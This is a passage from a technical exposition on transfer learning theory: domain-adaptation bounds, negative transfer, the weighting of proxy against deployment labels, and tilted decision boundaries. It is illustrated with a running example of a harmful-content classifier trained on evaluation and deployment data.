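This bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose evaluation scores are uniform between 0 and 2, traffic scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and everything above 1/2 is harmful. A threshold's deployment error is at most twice its proxy error, so ρ = 1, and 10,000 noise-free proxy labels reduce the deployment error to the order of 0.0001. But thresholds at 0 and 1 disagree on all of the traffic and only half of the evaluations, so D = 1/2. The bound therefore allows a deployment error of 1/2, the same as random guessing, however many proxy labels the developer has. Hanneke and Kpotufe compare each threshold only with the correct one, which still gives a distance of 1/4. Both distances come from thresholds that a few evaluation labels would rule out.

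An obvious fix is to calculate the distance only over classifiers with a small proxy excess risk. This works for the uniform scores, but for the evaluations concentrated near the boundary it still suggests a rate of 1/n_P instead of the faster n_P^(−1/ρ), because the distance treats errors on P and Q symmetrically. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) also points out that such localised distances cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation, where deployment labels are scarce or absent.

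The original distance has the advantage that a developer can estimate it from unlabelled conversations without assuming covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues do this by training a second classifier to tell evaluations from traffic. It should come from the family of disagreement regions, which are the sets of inputs on which two members of the original family disagree. If the best such classifier misidentifies 45% of each sample, D is about 0.1.

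Estimating D takes a lot of data. For the nine-number probe at 95% confidence, the bound's allowance for sampling error is about 0.57 with 10,000 conversations from each distribution, and 0.07 with a million from each. Unlabelled data also provide no information about λ. If evaluators and deployment reviewers apply different policies, D can be 0 while every classifier does badly on one of the two distributions.

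Mansour, Rostamizadeh and Mohri (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the distance to other losses, call it the discrepancy, and prove a bound that is often tighter. Suppose D = 0 and the same classifier is best on both distributions, with an error of 10% on each. Ben-David and colleagues' bound for this classifier is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, because λ is the sum of its errors on the two distributions. Mansour and colleagues' bound is 0.1. They also reweight the proxy examples to minimize the discrepancy, which is a linear program for classification errors.

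Ben-David and colleagues' analysis also covers weighted training. Any classifier's error on the weighted mixture differs from its deployment error by at most u(D + λ), where u is the proxy weight. They choose u by balancing this possible bias against the sampling error of the two datasets. On sentiment classification, intermediate weights did better than using either dataset alone or weighting every example equally. When D overstates the difference, as in the example with uniform scores, the method will put too little weight on the proxy data.

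### When the best classifiers differ

ρ can be finite only if the best proxy classifier is also a best classifier for deployment. Otherwise some classifier has E_P = 0 but E_Q > 0, and no power of E_Q can satisfy the inequality. Hanneke and Kpotufe don't assume η_P = η_Q, so the labels may be noisier in one sample than in the other.

However, covariate shift does not guarantee a shared best classifier. In the earlier example with conversations about explosives, the best threshold for the evaluations had a deployment excess risk of 0.20.

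This excess risk is an additive cost of borrowing. Hanneke and Kpotufe redefine ρ to compare each classifier's deployment error with that of the best proxy classifier. The proxy rate then becomes

deployment excess risk of the best proxy classifier + (d_H/n_P)^(1/((2−ν_P)ρ))

and more proxy labels reduce only the second term. For the nine-number probe with ρ = 1, borrowing beats the 500 deployment labels only if the additive cost is below about 0.06.

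With few deployment labels, no method can reliably avoid this additive term in the excess risk. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026) prove this in *Help Me Help You* using two rare kinds of conversation. Evaluators label both kinds harmless, but deployment reviewers label exactly one harmful. If each kind makes up less than about 1/(8n_Q) of the traffic, or 0.00025 for 500 labels, the deployment sample will probably contain neither. The learner then cannot tell which kind is harmful, and with probability at least 1/8 its excess risk is at least the additive term plus the ordinary error from learning on P. A more complicated argument extends the result to additive terms of order d_H/n_Q, which is 0.02 for the nine-number probe.

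### The weak modulus, and when both samples are needed

The same paper replaces ρ with a curve, which Hanneke and Kpotufe call the weak modulus of transfer:

δ(ε) = the largest E_Q(h) among classifiers with E_P(h) ≤ ε

The curve gives, for each ε, the largest excess error on the traffic among classifiers whose error on the evaluations is within ε of the best. A transfer exponent bounds this curve by a power of ε plus an additive term, and a divergence bounds it by ε plus a constant. In the example with uniform scores, the curve itself is 2ε for small ε.

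Let ε_P and ε_Q be the excess risks achievable from each sample on its own distribution. The best guarantee from the weak modulus is the smaller of ε_Q and δ(ε_P), up to constants and logarithmic factors, which is again the rate from the better sample alone.

But for some pairs of distributions, combining the samples is much better than using either one. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a regression example with two features, x₁ and x₂, and an outcome equal to x₁ plus noise. The features are always equal in the proxy data and independent in deployment. The family contains the predictors c·x₁ and c·x₂ for every number c. A learner can tell from proxy data that c should be close to 1, but not which feature the outcome depends on, and any predictor that uses x₂ has a deployment excess risk of at least 1.

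A few deployment labels are enough to determine which feature to use, and all the proxy labels then help to estimate c. In regression with squared loss, the excess risk falls as 1/n, so ignoring constants, it is about 0.002 with the 500 deployment labels alone and 0.0001 with both samples together. Something similar could happen with a safety classifier if every harmful evaluation prompt both named a weapon and asked for instructions, but only the request for instructions mattered in deployment.

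To capture this, Hanneke and Kpotufe define a strong modulus, which is roughly the largest excess deployment error E_Q among classifiers whose error is within ε_Q of the best on deployment data and within ε_P of the best on proxy data. Their adaptive method achieves the rate this modulus gives, up to constants, whereas merging the samples can give a worse rate than using the better sample alone.

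The strong modulus gives no improvement when both the loss and the family are convex. A family is convex if the average of any two members is also a member. This result does not apply to the regression example because the average of x₁ and x₂ is not in the family. If the developer allowed every combination w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the proxy data would determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. The developer would have to use the 500 deployment labels to determine how to split that sum between the features, and the rate would return to about 0.002.

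Training an ordinary linear probe with logistic loss and evaluating it by the same loss is also a convex problem, so the strong modulus gives no better guarantee than using only the more useful of the two samples. But safety teams usually evaluate probes by their classification errors, and the theory for training with one loss and evaluating by another is still open.

There is also no improvement for noise-free thresholds when evaluators and deployment reviewers use different boundaries. Suppose traffic scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the evaluators' boundary is 0.3 and the reviewers' boundary is 0.5. If the deployment labels narrow the threshold to between 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold in that range that best fits the evaluations is 0.4, which is as far from the correct boundary as any threshold in the range. Once deployment data alone can achieve an excess risk below 0.2, the evaluations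 no longer improve the guarantee, and relying on them can make the classifier worse.

Chen and Feng note that transfer exponents, divergences and the weak modulus depend only on P, Q and the family of classifiers. They do not change with the proxy weight u, even though u determines which mixture of P and Q the classifier learns from.

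## How pooling weakens or reverses a decision

A developer who pools the two samples trains on a mixture of P and Q, and a classifier that suits the mixture may not suit the deployment data. Whether the proxy data hurts performance, which is called negative transfer, depends on the training method. In *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) therefore compare the same method trained with and without the proxy data. Comparing the best possible methods would not reveal negative transfer, because the best method can always ignore the proxy data.

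In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) gave an early demonstration that pooling can help or hurt. They used records of which meeting invitations 21 people accepted, and predicted one person's answers from 2 to 32 of that person's own examples plus all of another person's. Adding data from a similar person raised accuracy, while adding data from a dissimilar one could lower it.

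### Local votes

Chen and Feng trace negative transfer to individual inputs. The label margin of a conversation x is 2η(x) − 1, which runs from −1 (always labelled harmless) to 1 (always labelled harmful). The local vote at x is the density of inputs there times the label margin:

v_Q(x) = q(x) · (2η_Q(x) − 1)

v_P(x) = p(x) · (2η_P(x) − 1)

q is the density of the traffic and p that of the evaluations. The sign of a vote gives the more likely label. Its size depends on how common such conversations are and how one-sided their labels are.

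In the mixture, harmful examples have density (1 − u) q η_Q + u p η_P at x, and harmless examples have density (1 − u) q (1 − η_Q) + u p (1 − η_P). Subtracting the second from the first gives the mixture vote:

(1 − u) v_Q(x) + u v_P(x)

With enough data, a flexible classifier trained on the mixture flags x when this sum is positive.

In Chen and Feng's example, the deployment vote is 0.2 and the proxy vote is −0.3. If the proxy data gets weight u, the mixture vote is 0.2(1 − u) − 0.3u, or 0.2 − 0.5u. This is positive for small u, zero at u = 0.4 and negative above that. A developer who gives the proxy data half the weight therefore gets the wrong decision at x.

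### The weight at which a decision reverses

Suppose the two votes have opposite signs, and let r be the size of the proxy vote divided by the size of the deployment vote (r is a ratio here, not a radius). Dividing the mixture vote by the deployment vote gives (1 − u) − ur. This is zero at

u = 1/(1 + r)

and the decision reverses at any higher proxy weight. In the example, r = 1.5 and the threshold is 0.4. The condition for reversal can also be written as a product of three ratios:

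u/(1 − u) × p(x)/q(x) × |2η_P(x) − 1| / |2η_Q(x) − 1| > 1

The ratio of the weights is the same for every conversation, but the ratios of the frequencies and the label margins vary. At u = 1/3, the evaluations have half the weight of the traffic. If a conversation is three times as common in the evaluations as in the traffic, and its label margins are equal in size but opposite in sign, the product of the three ratios is 1/2 × 3 × 1 = 1.5. This is greater than 1, so pooling reverses the decision even though the traffic has most of the weight.

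Under proportional pooling, the first ratio is n_P/n_Q, which is 20 in the running example. An opposing proxy vote therefore produces a tie when it is one twentieth as large as the deployment vote. For a conversation that is equally common in both samples and has 90% harmful deployment labels (η_Q = 0.9), an almost even split in the proxy labels can reverse the decision. The merged file favors the wrong label whenever η_P is below 0.48.

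Proxy and deployment votes never conflict under covariate shift or under Cai and Wei's assumptions. At the other extreme, Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a single input that is always harmful in deployment but always labelled harmless in the proxy data. There r = 1, and pooling always gives the wrong answer when n_P exceeds n_Q, even though one deployment label is enough to classify the input correctly.

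The same global weight applies to all conversations. Suppose that requests for weapons have a deployment vote of 0.05 and a proxy vote of 0.30, because the evaluations contain many clear cases. Also suppose that veiled threats have the votes from Chen and Feng's example, because evaluators often mistake them for harmless chat.

| Proxy weight u | Mixture vote, requests for weapons | Mixture vote, veiled threats |
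|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | −0.28 |

Any u above 0.4 reverses the decision on veiled threats, but lowering u to prevent this loses part of the gain on weapons. Overall accuracy might even improve at u = 0.95 on a test set with few veiled threats. The developer could avoid the compromise by using a separate weight for each topic, but would need to know which topics to separate.

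### When a little proxy data helps and a lot hurts

Because u rises with n_P under proportional pooling, the same proxy source can help at first and then do harm. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, work this out for a threshold on a single score. Harmful and harmless scores each follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the correct threshold for the proxy data lies a distance Δ from the correct one for deployment. Scores between the two thresholds have opposing votes. The method places its threshold midway between the average harmful score and the average harmless score in the merged data. The expected squared error of that threshold is

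1/(n_P + n_Q) + (uΔ)²

The first term is noise, which shrinks as the number of proxy labels grows. The second is bias, which grows towards Δ² as u approaches 1. Pooling helps only if their sum is below the deployment-only value of 1/n_Q, which requires Δ² to be below 1/n_P + 1/n_Q.

With 500 deployment labels and Δ = 0.05, the squared error is 0.0020 without proxy data. It falls to 0.0016 with 333 proxy labels, returns to 0.0020 with 2,000 and reaches 0.0024 with 10,000. Pooling the full proxy sample therefore increases the error, even though the difference is only a twentieth of a standard deviation, which the developer would struggle to detect from 500 labels.

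De Silva and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained a network to tell birds from cats, adding rotated images to a small set of upright ones. Small rotations always helped. At rotations of 60 and 135 degrees, the error on upright images fell at first as rotated images were added, but it had risen again by the time there were twenty for each upright one. The pattern didn't appear when ImageNet photographs were added to a training set for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, where the error fell steadily. When the researchers knew which images came from the other distribution and weighted the two sets accordingly, adding more of these images no longer raised the error.

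### Mistakes that are cheap in training

Proxy data can do harm without reversing a decision. At u = 0.36, the mixture vote for veiled threats is 0.02, a tenth of the deployment vote. The correct decision is still to flag them, but passing one now adds only a tenth as much to the expected training loss as to the expected loss on the traffic. With limited data or a restricted model, training leaves some mistakes uncorrected, and correcting these would do little to lower the training loss.

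The retained vote is the ratio of the mixture vote to the deployment vote. It equals (1 − u) − ur where the proxy and deployment votes oppose each other and (1 − u) + ur where they agree. Mistakes are penalized more heavily in training than on deployment when the retained vote is above 1, and less heavily when it is below 1.

A mistake at x can add little to the pooled error even when the proxy labels never favor the wrong answer. If the proxy labels at x are equally likely to be either class, then r = 0 and the retained vote is 1 − u, which is 1/21 under the developer's proportional pooling. Pooling then adds twenty times as much data but no information about the decision at x.

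Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier on product photos from Amazon and tested it on photos from a digital camera. They distorted a random 70% of the Amazon images and assigned random labels to a separately drawn 70%. Random labels dilute the correct answer but don't systematically favor a wrong one. With 10% of the camera training images labelled, using the Amazon data lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points compared with the same method trained without them. With 50% labelled, it lowered accuracy by 18.8 points. When they distorted only the images, in a comparison of webcam and camera photos, the source data still helped.

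The loss grew with the number of deployment labels, whereas Rosenstein and colleagues found that both the benefit and the harm of borrowing faded as such labels accumulated. One likely reason is that the image classifier's objective adds the average loss on each sample, so u stays at 1/2 however many deployment labels there are. Rosenstein and colleagues' method could learn from the data how closely to tie the two people's models together. *Transfer Learning in High-Dimensional Clustering* (2026) simulated the related problem of grouping unlabelled data into clusters, and also found negative transfer to be most widespread where the deployment data were most informative. Pooling generally lost less there than using the proxy data alone.

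### The conversion curve

Chen and Feng combine the two harms in a single curve. They analyse support vector machines, which give each input a score f(x) and minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), where the label y is 1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. They clip scores to between −1 and 1, which never increases this loss. The excess hinge loss on deployment is at least as large as the excess risk, and is exactly twice the excess risk for a classifier that outputs only 1 or −1.

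For proxy weight u, the conversion curve Ψ_u(t) is the largest excess hinge loss on deployment among scores whose excess hinge loss on the mixture is at most t. It resembles Hanneke and Kpotufe's weak modulus, but it limits the loss on the mixture, so it changes with u.

Chen and Feng's theorem gives the curve exactly, for any pair of distributions and any u below 1:

Ψ_u(t) = H(u) + ∫₀^min(t, V) A(s) ds

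- H(u) is the deployment loss from getting every tied or reversed input wrong. Such mistakes add nothing to the mixture's excess loss, so they are possible even at t = 0.
- A is the deployment cost of a mistake per unit of mixture cost, which is 1 divided by the retained vote. The integral takes the inputs whose decision survives in order, from the highest value of A to the lowest.
- V is the mixture loss from getting all those surviving inputs wrong. Beyond it, every decision is already wrong and the curve is flat.

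The proof treats finding the worst case as a fractional knapsack problem. A mistake on a surviving input can add to both the deployment loss and the mixture loss. To maximize deployment loss while keeping mixture loss at most t, the proof picks the mistakes that add the most deployment loss per unit of mixture loss first. This solution is exact because scores can take any value between −1 and 1, so the last mistake can be included in part.

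Chen and Feng's supplement gives an example with three kinds of conversation, all harmful and equally common in the traffic. They make up 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 of the evaluations, where the first two kinds are always labeled "harmless" and the third is always labeled "harmful". At u = 1/2, the retained votes are −1/4, 1/4 and 1.

The first kind has reversed, so the curve starts at H = 2/3, which means that even a classifier that learned this mixture perfectly would miss a third of the harmful traffic. The second kind has not reversed and has A = 4, so as t rises from 0 to 1/6, the permitted deployment loss rises four times as fast, from 2/3 to 4/3. The third kind, with A = 1, comes in after that, and the curve reaches its maximum of 2 at t = 5/6, where the classifier misses all the harmful traffic.

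Chen and Feng derive a deployment guarantee by bounding the mixture loss t that a weighted support vector machine can reach with the two samples, then evaluating Ψ_u(t). Pooling improves the guarantee if Ψ_u(t) is below the same sampling bound applied to deployment data alone. A confident proxy can reduce t by making the mixture easier to learn, but it can also raise the curve Ψ_u if some of its votes nearly cancel deployment votes.

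Near-cancellation can also slow the rate. Suppose mistakes on traffic with a retained vote between 0 and ε add at most order ε to the deployment loss. If the mixture loss is t, mistakes on traffic with a larger retained vote add at most t/ε. Setting the two bounds equal gives ε = √t, so a mixture loss of 0.0001 allows a deployment loss of order 0.01, plus H(u) for traffic whose decision pooling reverses.

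Calculating the curve requires both input densities and both regression functions, so a developer cannot do it from labels alone. The curve is also a worst case, because an actual classifier need not concentrate its mistakes where training penalizes them least.

### An eightfold difference between mixtures with the same correct decisions

Suppose x is a single number, spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both samples, and the deployment label margin is x/4. The correct rule flags positive values, but the evidence is weak everywhere, with η_Q between 0.375 and 0.625. Chen and Feng compare two proxies at u = 1/2. The reinforcing proxy has three times the deployment margin, and the opposing proxy has −1/2 times it, so the opposing proxy's labels favor the wrong decision at every x.

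Both mixtures have the same correct decisions as deployment. The retained vote is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 everywhere with the reinforcing proxy and (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4 everywhere with the opposing one. No decision has reversed, so H = 0, and the curves are straight lines up to a maximum of 1/4:

- reinforcing proxy: Ψ(t) = t/2
- opposing proxy: Ψ(t) = 4t

If training brings the mixture loss down to 0.05 in both cases, the guarantee on deployment loss is 0.025 with the first proxy and 0.20 with the second. Chen and Feng set the deployment-only guarantee at 0.10, so the first proxy helps and the second hurts. The values 0.05 and 0.10 are illustrative and not derived from particular sample sizes. A guarantee of 0.20 is very weak, since getting every decision wrong would give a loss of only 0.25.

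For the opposing proxy, r = 1/2 at every x, and all decisions reverse at u = 2/3. Proportional pooling reaches that weight when n_P = 2n_Q. With 500 deployment labels, 1,000 of these proxy labels are enough to make pooling useless, because the conversion curve then gives only the trivial guarantee of 0.25 for any mixture loss. With more than 1,000, a classifier that learned the mixture perfectly would make the wrong decision for every conversation, even though the proxy labels are nearly random, with η_P between 0.44 and 0.56.

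The table shows the results at other weights with 10,000 of these proxy labels. Its second column gives the number of equally weighted labels that would produce the same sampling bound in Chen and Feng's analysis. This number is the smaller of n_Q/(1 − u) and n_P/u.

| Proxy weight u | Equivalent labels for learning the mixture | Deployment loss allowed per unit of mixture loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 |
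| 1/3 | 750 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 10,500 | all decisions reversed |

No positive weight on this proxy improves the deployment guarantee. Even if the mixture loss fell in inverse proportion to the number of equivalent labels, the guarantee would be a third worse at u = 1/3 than at u = 0, and twice as bad at u = 1/2. Proportional pooling maximises the second column, which may be why it looks attractive. A developer who knew that the proxy's labels were systematically wrong could, however, reverse them.

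### The spiral simulation

Chen and Feng test these effects on synthetic data with a curved boundary. Inputs are points in the plane scattered around two interleaved spiral arms. The more likely label depends on which arm is closer, and it becomes more certain farther from the boundary between them. Proxy and deployment inputs have the same distribution throughout, so only the labels can differ.

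There are always 50 deployment labels. The simulation varies one feature of the proxy data at a time:

- **Sample size:** between 10 and 1,600 proxy labels, with the same label probabilities as deployment.
- **Label strength:** 1,000 proxy labels that favor the correct decision everywhere, but whose label margin is the deployment margin raised to a power γ between 0.5 and 64. This power plays the part of the relative signal exponent, so labels weaken as it rises.
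- **Rotation:** 1,000 proxy labels from a spiral turned by between 0 and 180 degrees, which moves the boundary.

Chen and Feng trained Gaussian support vector machines on the deployment data alone, on the pooled data (u = 0.95 with 1,000 proxy labels), and on the two samples weighted equally (u = 1/2). For each setting, they ran 1,000 replications and measured excess risk on 20,000 fresh inputs, using the known probabilities.

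A fourth method chose the weight by cross-validation. Its candidates gave each proxy label between 1/64 and 32 times the weight of a deployment label, and also included u = 0 and u = 1/2. The method split the 50 deployment labels into five parts, trained on four of them plus all the proxy data, and measured the hinge loss on the fifth. It repeated this for each part and for five different splits. If the best candidate's average loss was more than 0.01 below that of deployment-only training, the method retrained on all the data at the chosen weight. Otherwise, it used no proxy data. This practical rule has no proven guarantee, unlike the selector that Chen and Feng analyse theoretically.

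When the label probabilities were the same in the proxy and deployment data, pooling did almost as well as an oracle that picked the best fitted candidate in each replication. Cross-validation did much better than deployment-only training but worse than pooling at the largest proxy samples. With few deployment labels, checking whether to borrow from the proxy data reduces performance even when borrowing is the right choice.

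Pooling performed worse as the proxy labels weakened, even though the correct decision for each input stayed the same. At γ = 64, a deployment margin of 0.8 becomes a proxy margin of less than one in a million, so most proxy labels on doubtful inputs were noise. Cross-validation limited the damage by giving the proxy data less weight as their labels weakened.

Rotation produced the largest losses. At 90 degrees, pooling was already worse than deployment-only training and repeatedly made the same wrong decisions over broad regions. Cross-validation gave the proxy data substantial weight at small angles, cut that weight sharply as the two boundaries moved apart, and returned to deployment-only training at large angles, matching its risk. At 135 degrees, it chose deployment-only training in all 100 extra replications that Chen and Feng ran to map the errors.

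Those maps show that the two fixed weights failed in different ways at 135 degrees. With equal weights, opposing votes nearly cancelled in many places, and the decisions there changed from one training sample to the next. Under pooling, the retained vote was about −0.9 where the margins were equal and opposite, so the classifier was consistently wrong there. Retraining on a new sample would reveal the unstable decisions, but detecting the consistent errors requires deployment labels.

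A separate experiment at u = 1/2 compared the classifier's performance on the mixture and on deployment data. As the proxy spiral turned, the classifier could remain accurate on the mixture while its deployment loss rose. Between 60 and 90 degrees, that loss passed the level reached by training on deployment data alone. At 180 degrees the two spirals have opposite labels, so every classifier is optimal for the mixture. A developer who monitored accuracy only on held-out data from the merged file could miss the rise in deployment loss.

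The simulation favors borrowing in one respect. Chen and Feng fixed the kernel width and regularisation for all methods after a pilot with 1,000 matching proxy labels and equal weights, and settings tuned for 50 labels might have improved the deployment-only baseline. The simulation is also an easy test for cross-validation, because a rotation changes labels over such large parts of the input space that 50 deployment labels are enough to detect it. A proxy that was wrong only about a rare kind of conversation would be much harder to detect.

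## Why more proxy data can stop helping

In De Silva and colleagues' threshold example, pooling 10,000 proxy labels with 500 deployment labels raised the squared error from 0.0020 to 0.0024. A smaller proxy weight prevents this harm, but even then the proxy labels are worth far less than their number suggests. The correct thresholds for the two distributions are 0.05 apart, so at proxy weight u the squared error is

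(1 − u)²/n_Q + u²/n_P + u² · 0.05²

The best weight is about 0.43, which brings the error down to 0.0011. About 885 deployment labels alone would do as well, so the 10,000 proxy labels are worth 385. The general formula for their worth is

1/(1/n_P + gap²)

where the gap is the distance between the two thresholds. The term 1/n_P reflects uncertainty about the proxy distribution, and it shrinks as the developer adds proxy labels. The gap concerns how the proxy relates to deployment, and no number of proxy labels reduces it. With unlimited proxy labels, the developer would know the proxy threshold exactly, but it would still be 0.05 from the right one. The labels would then be worth 400.

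Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derive the same formula for estimating an average of d numbers, where the ceiling is d/gap². They also trained sentiment classifiers on IMDb reviews, using Rotten Tomatoes reviews as the substitute data. At the best weight, test error always fell as they added substitute reviews, but without weighting it could rise.

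*Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) describes a similar decline for one regression method, whose benefit rises up to an optimal number of source samples and then falls. Such a decline is a fault of the method, because a learner can always discard surplus data. A ceiling on the benefit is more serious because it can apply to every method.

### Tilted boundaries

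Chen and Feng prove a ceiling of this kind for classification. In their model, proxy and deployment inputs have the same uniform distribution over a ball in two or more dimensions, and the label margins are

2η_Q(x) − 1 = c(x) · (w_Q · x)

2η_P(x) − 1 = c(x) · (w_P · x)

Here w_Q is an unknown vector of length 1, and c(x) is a positive factor that depends only on how far x is from the centre. The correct rule flags x when w_Q · x is positive, so the boundary is flat and passes through the centre. The proxy vector has a part along w_Q and a part across it:

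w_P = s · w_Q + r, where r is perpendicular to w_Q and has length τ

The number s is the aligned strength and τ is the tilt.

For example, one input might measure how specific a request for dangerous instructions is, and the other how hostile its tone is, both relative to the average. If deployment reviewers consider only specificity, while evaluators also consider hostility but give it a tenth of the weight they give specificity, then s = 1 and τ = 0.1. The evaluators' boundary is 5.7 degrees from the correct one, and the two disagree on about 3% of conversations, all of them close to the boundary.

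Over all pairs with aligned strength s and a tilt of at most τ, the minimax rate is

1 / (n_Q + n_P s²/(1 + n_P τ²))

with constants that depend on the dimension and on fixed limits on the signal. (The logistic model in *Robust Transfer Learning with Unreliable Source Data* has a rate of similar form.) The proxy labels are therefore worth s²/(1/n_P + τ²) deployment labels, and this number can never exceed s²/τ². The table shows their worth for s = 1, ignoring constants.

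| Tilt τ | Angle between boundaries | 100 proxy labels | 1,000 proxy labels | 10,000 proxy labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 99 | 909 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 16.7° | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

At a tilt of τ = 0.1, the first 100 proxy labels are equivalent to 50 deployment labels, and the next 9,900 add the equivalent of only 49 more. With all 10,000 proxy labels, a developer who has 500 deployment labels gets an effective sample of 599, which improves the rate from 0.0020 to 0.0017. The tilt would have to be below about 0.044, or 2.5 degrees, for the 10,000 proxy labels to double the effective sample.

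Cleaner labels don't raise the ceiling. If crowd workers apply the evaluators' policy but randomly flip 30% of the labels, s and τ both fall to 0.4 times their previous values. The ceiling stays at 100, and 10,000 of these noisier labels are worth 94. To raise the ceiling, the developer has to reduce the angle between the boundaries, perhaps by rewriting the evaluators' guidelines to match the reviewers'.

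Every boundary in the model passes through the centre, so the model leaves out the simplest kind of policy difference, where evaluators and reviewers rank conversations identically but use different cutoffs.

### Two deployment boundaries, one proxy distribution

The ceiling exists because a developer could know the proxy distribution perfectly and still not know the deployment boundary. If proxy evaluators consider only specificity, their evaluations will look the same whether deployment reviewers treat a hostile tone as slightly aggravating or as slightly mitigating (because it suggests venting rather than planning).

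Chen and Feng make this precise with two possible deployment vectors and one proxy vector. For an angle θ,

w_Q = (cos θ, sin θ) or (cos θ, −sin θ)

w_P = (s/cos θ, 0)

Both pairs have aligned strength s and tilt s · tan θ, so both belong to the class if s · tan θ is at most τ. Only deployment labels can distinguish them, and this takes on the order of 1/θ² labels. With fewer, any method has a substantial chance of choosing badly for at least one pair.

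A bad choice adds risk in the wedge between the two boundaries. The wedge contains a share of the traffic proportional to θ, and the label margins there are also of order θ, so the excess risk is of order θ². At the largest angle the class allows, tan θ = τ/s, so the excess risk is about τ²/s², the reciprocal of the ceiling.

When the proxy sample is finite, the angle can be slightly larger, because the two proxy distributions can differ by an amount too small to detect with n_P labels. Then s · tan θ can be as large as about τ + 1/√n_P, whose square is τ² + 1/n_P up to a factor of two. If the developer has enough deployment labels to rule out such an angle, the proof uses a smaller angle, of order 1/√n_Q, which gives the deployment-only rate of 1/n_Q.

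The argument requires at least two dimensions. In one dimension, with the boundary fixed at zero, the classifier only has to learn which side to flag, and the probability of getting this wrong from deployment labels alone falls exponentially with n_Q.

The worst case covers every tilt up to τ, so the relevant τ is the largest tilt the developer cannot rule out. If the actual tilt is smaller, borrowing may work better than guaranteed, but the developer cannot learn this from proxy labels alone.

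### How the best weight behaves

A weighted support vector machine reaches this rate if the developer knows s and τ. Training on the mixture replaces w_Q with (1 − u) w_Q + u w_P, which has strength (1 − u) + us along the deployment direction and tilt uτ across it. Ignoring constants, Chen and Feng's bound on the excess risk is

((1 − u)²/n_Q + u²/n_P + u²τ²) / ((1 − u) + us)²

The numerator adds the sampling noise from each dataset to the error from the tilt, and the denominator increases both when the mixture retains little of the deployment signal. When s = 1, the bound is the squared error from the threshold example, with τ in place of the gap.

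For the developer's two samples and τ = 0.1, the best proxy weight is about 0.17. Proportional pooling sets u = 0.95 and raises the bound to 0.0092, more than four times the deployment-only value. Even with unlimited proxy labels, the best weight would still be about 0.17, so the weight on each proxy label should shrink as more are added.

### Why poor coverage and weak labels have no such ceiling

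In the running example, 10,000 proxy labels are worth 100 deployment labels under covariate shift with κ = 4, or under Cai and Wei's assumptions with γ = 3. They are worth almost the same at a tilt of 0.1. In either of the first two models, a million proxy labels would be worth 1,000 deployment labels, and 100 million would be worth 10,000, but with the tilt, no number of proxy labels would be worth more than 100 deployment labels.

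In those models, by contrast, the proxy distribution determines the correct decisions. Kpotufe and Martinet assume that η_P = η_Q, and Cai and Wei assume that the two are never on opposite sides of 1/2. In the simplified version that introduces Cai and Wei's model, η_P = φ(η_Q) for an increasing function φ with φ(1/2) = 1/2. The condition φ(1/2) = 1/2 keeps the boundary in place, so a developer who knew η_P exactly could determine every correct decision. Poor coverage and weak labels slow learning about P, but more proxy labels can always make up for that, as long as κ and γ are finite.

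The flat boundary doesn't cause the ceiling, because when τ = 0 the worth of the proxy labels grows without limit in Chen and Feng's model too.

Cai and Wei's rate depends on the assumption that φ(1/2) = 1/2, which is easy to overlook. One of their motivating examples, concept drift, can violate it. In concept drift, label probabilities change over time, as the incidence of a disease in a group of patients might when treatments improve. If the probability for some patients falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the correct decision for them changes, and the rate no longer applies.

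A relation that only deployment labels can settle doesn't always make the proxy nearly worthless. With one unknown coefficient in Maity and colleagues' model, matching the rate of 500 deployment labels plus unlimited proxy labels would take about 250,000 deployment labels alone, since the boundary can have any smooth shape but the correction is a single number. In the tilted-boundary class, the developer knows a limit on the size of the tilt but not its direction. Finding the correction is then about as hard as learning the flat boundary from scratch. (A misfit like Reeve and colleagues' Δ is worse still, because their correction cannot remove it at any sample size.)

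### More sources instead of more labels

The same two kinds of uncertainty appear in estimation problems with several proxy sources. *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning* (2026) gives the minimax rate when limits on each source's bias are known. The rate combines the largest squared bias among the sources used with a variance that falls as their total sample grows, so more labels from the same sources reduce only the variance.

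Adding new proxy sources may help more than collecting more data from existing ones. *Minimax optimal adaptive structured transfer learning through semi-parametric domain-varying coefficient model* (2026) studies a regression whose coefficients vary across domains with smoothness β. As each of a fixed number of source domains supplies more data, the error bound is flat at first, then falls, then reaches a second plateau. When that plateau is below the target-only error, it is proportional to K^(−2β), where K is the number of source domains. With β = 2, doubling the number of domains would lower the plateau by a factor of 16.

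For the developer, this suggests labelling conversations from several evaluation sets with different guidelines or dates, instead of adding to the largest one. This helps only if the relation changes from set to set in a regular pattern that extends to deployment. Evaluation sets that all share the same bias would not help.

### A proxy that is reliably wrong

The tilted-boundary rate is 1/n_Q whether a proxy's aligned strength is zero or negative. But a proxy known to have negative strength can be very informative, because reversing its labels makes the strength positive. The strength could be negative if the evaluation file records "passed the safety check" as 1 and the deployment file records "harmful" as 1.

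Chen and Feng use a separate, deliberately simple class to show what reweighting can't do with such a proxy. Either every conversation should be flagged or every conversation should be passed, and the learner doesn't know which. Deployment labels are right 75% to 81% of the time on average, while proxy labels are wrong 95% to 97.5% of the time. A learner who knows that the proxy is reversed can take the majority proxy label and do the opposite. The expected excess risk is then at most

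(5/8) · 0.19^(n_P/2)

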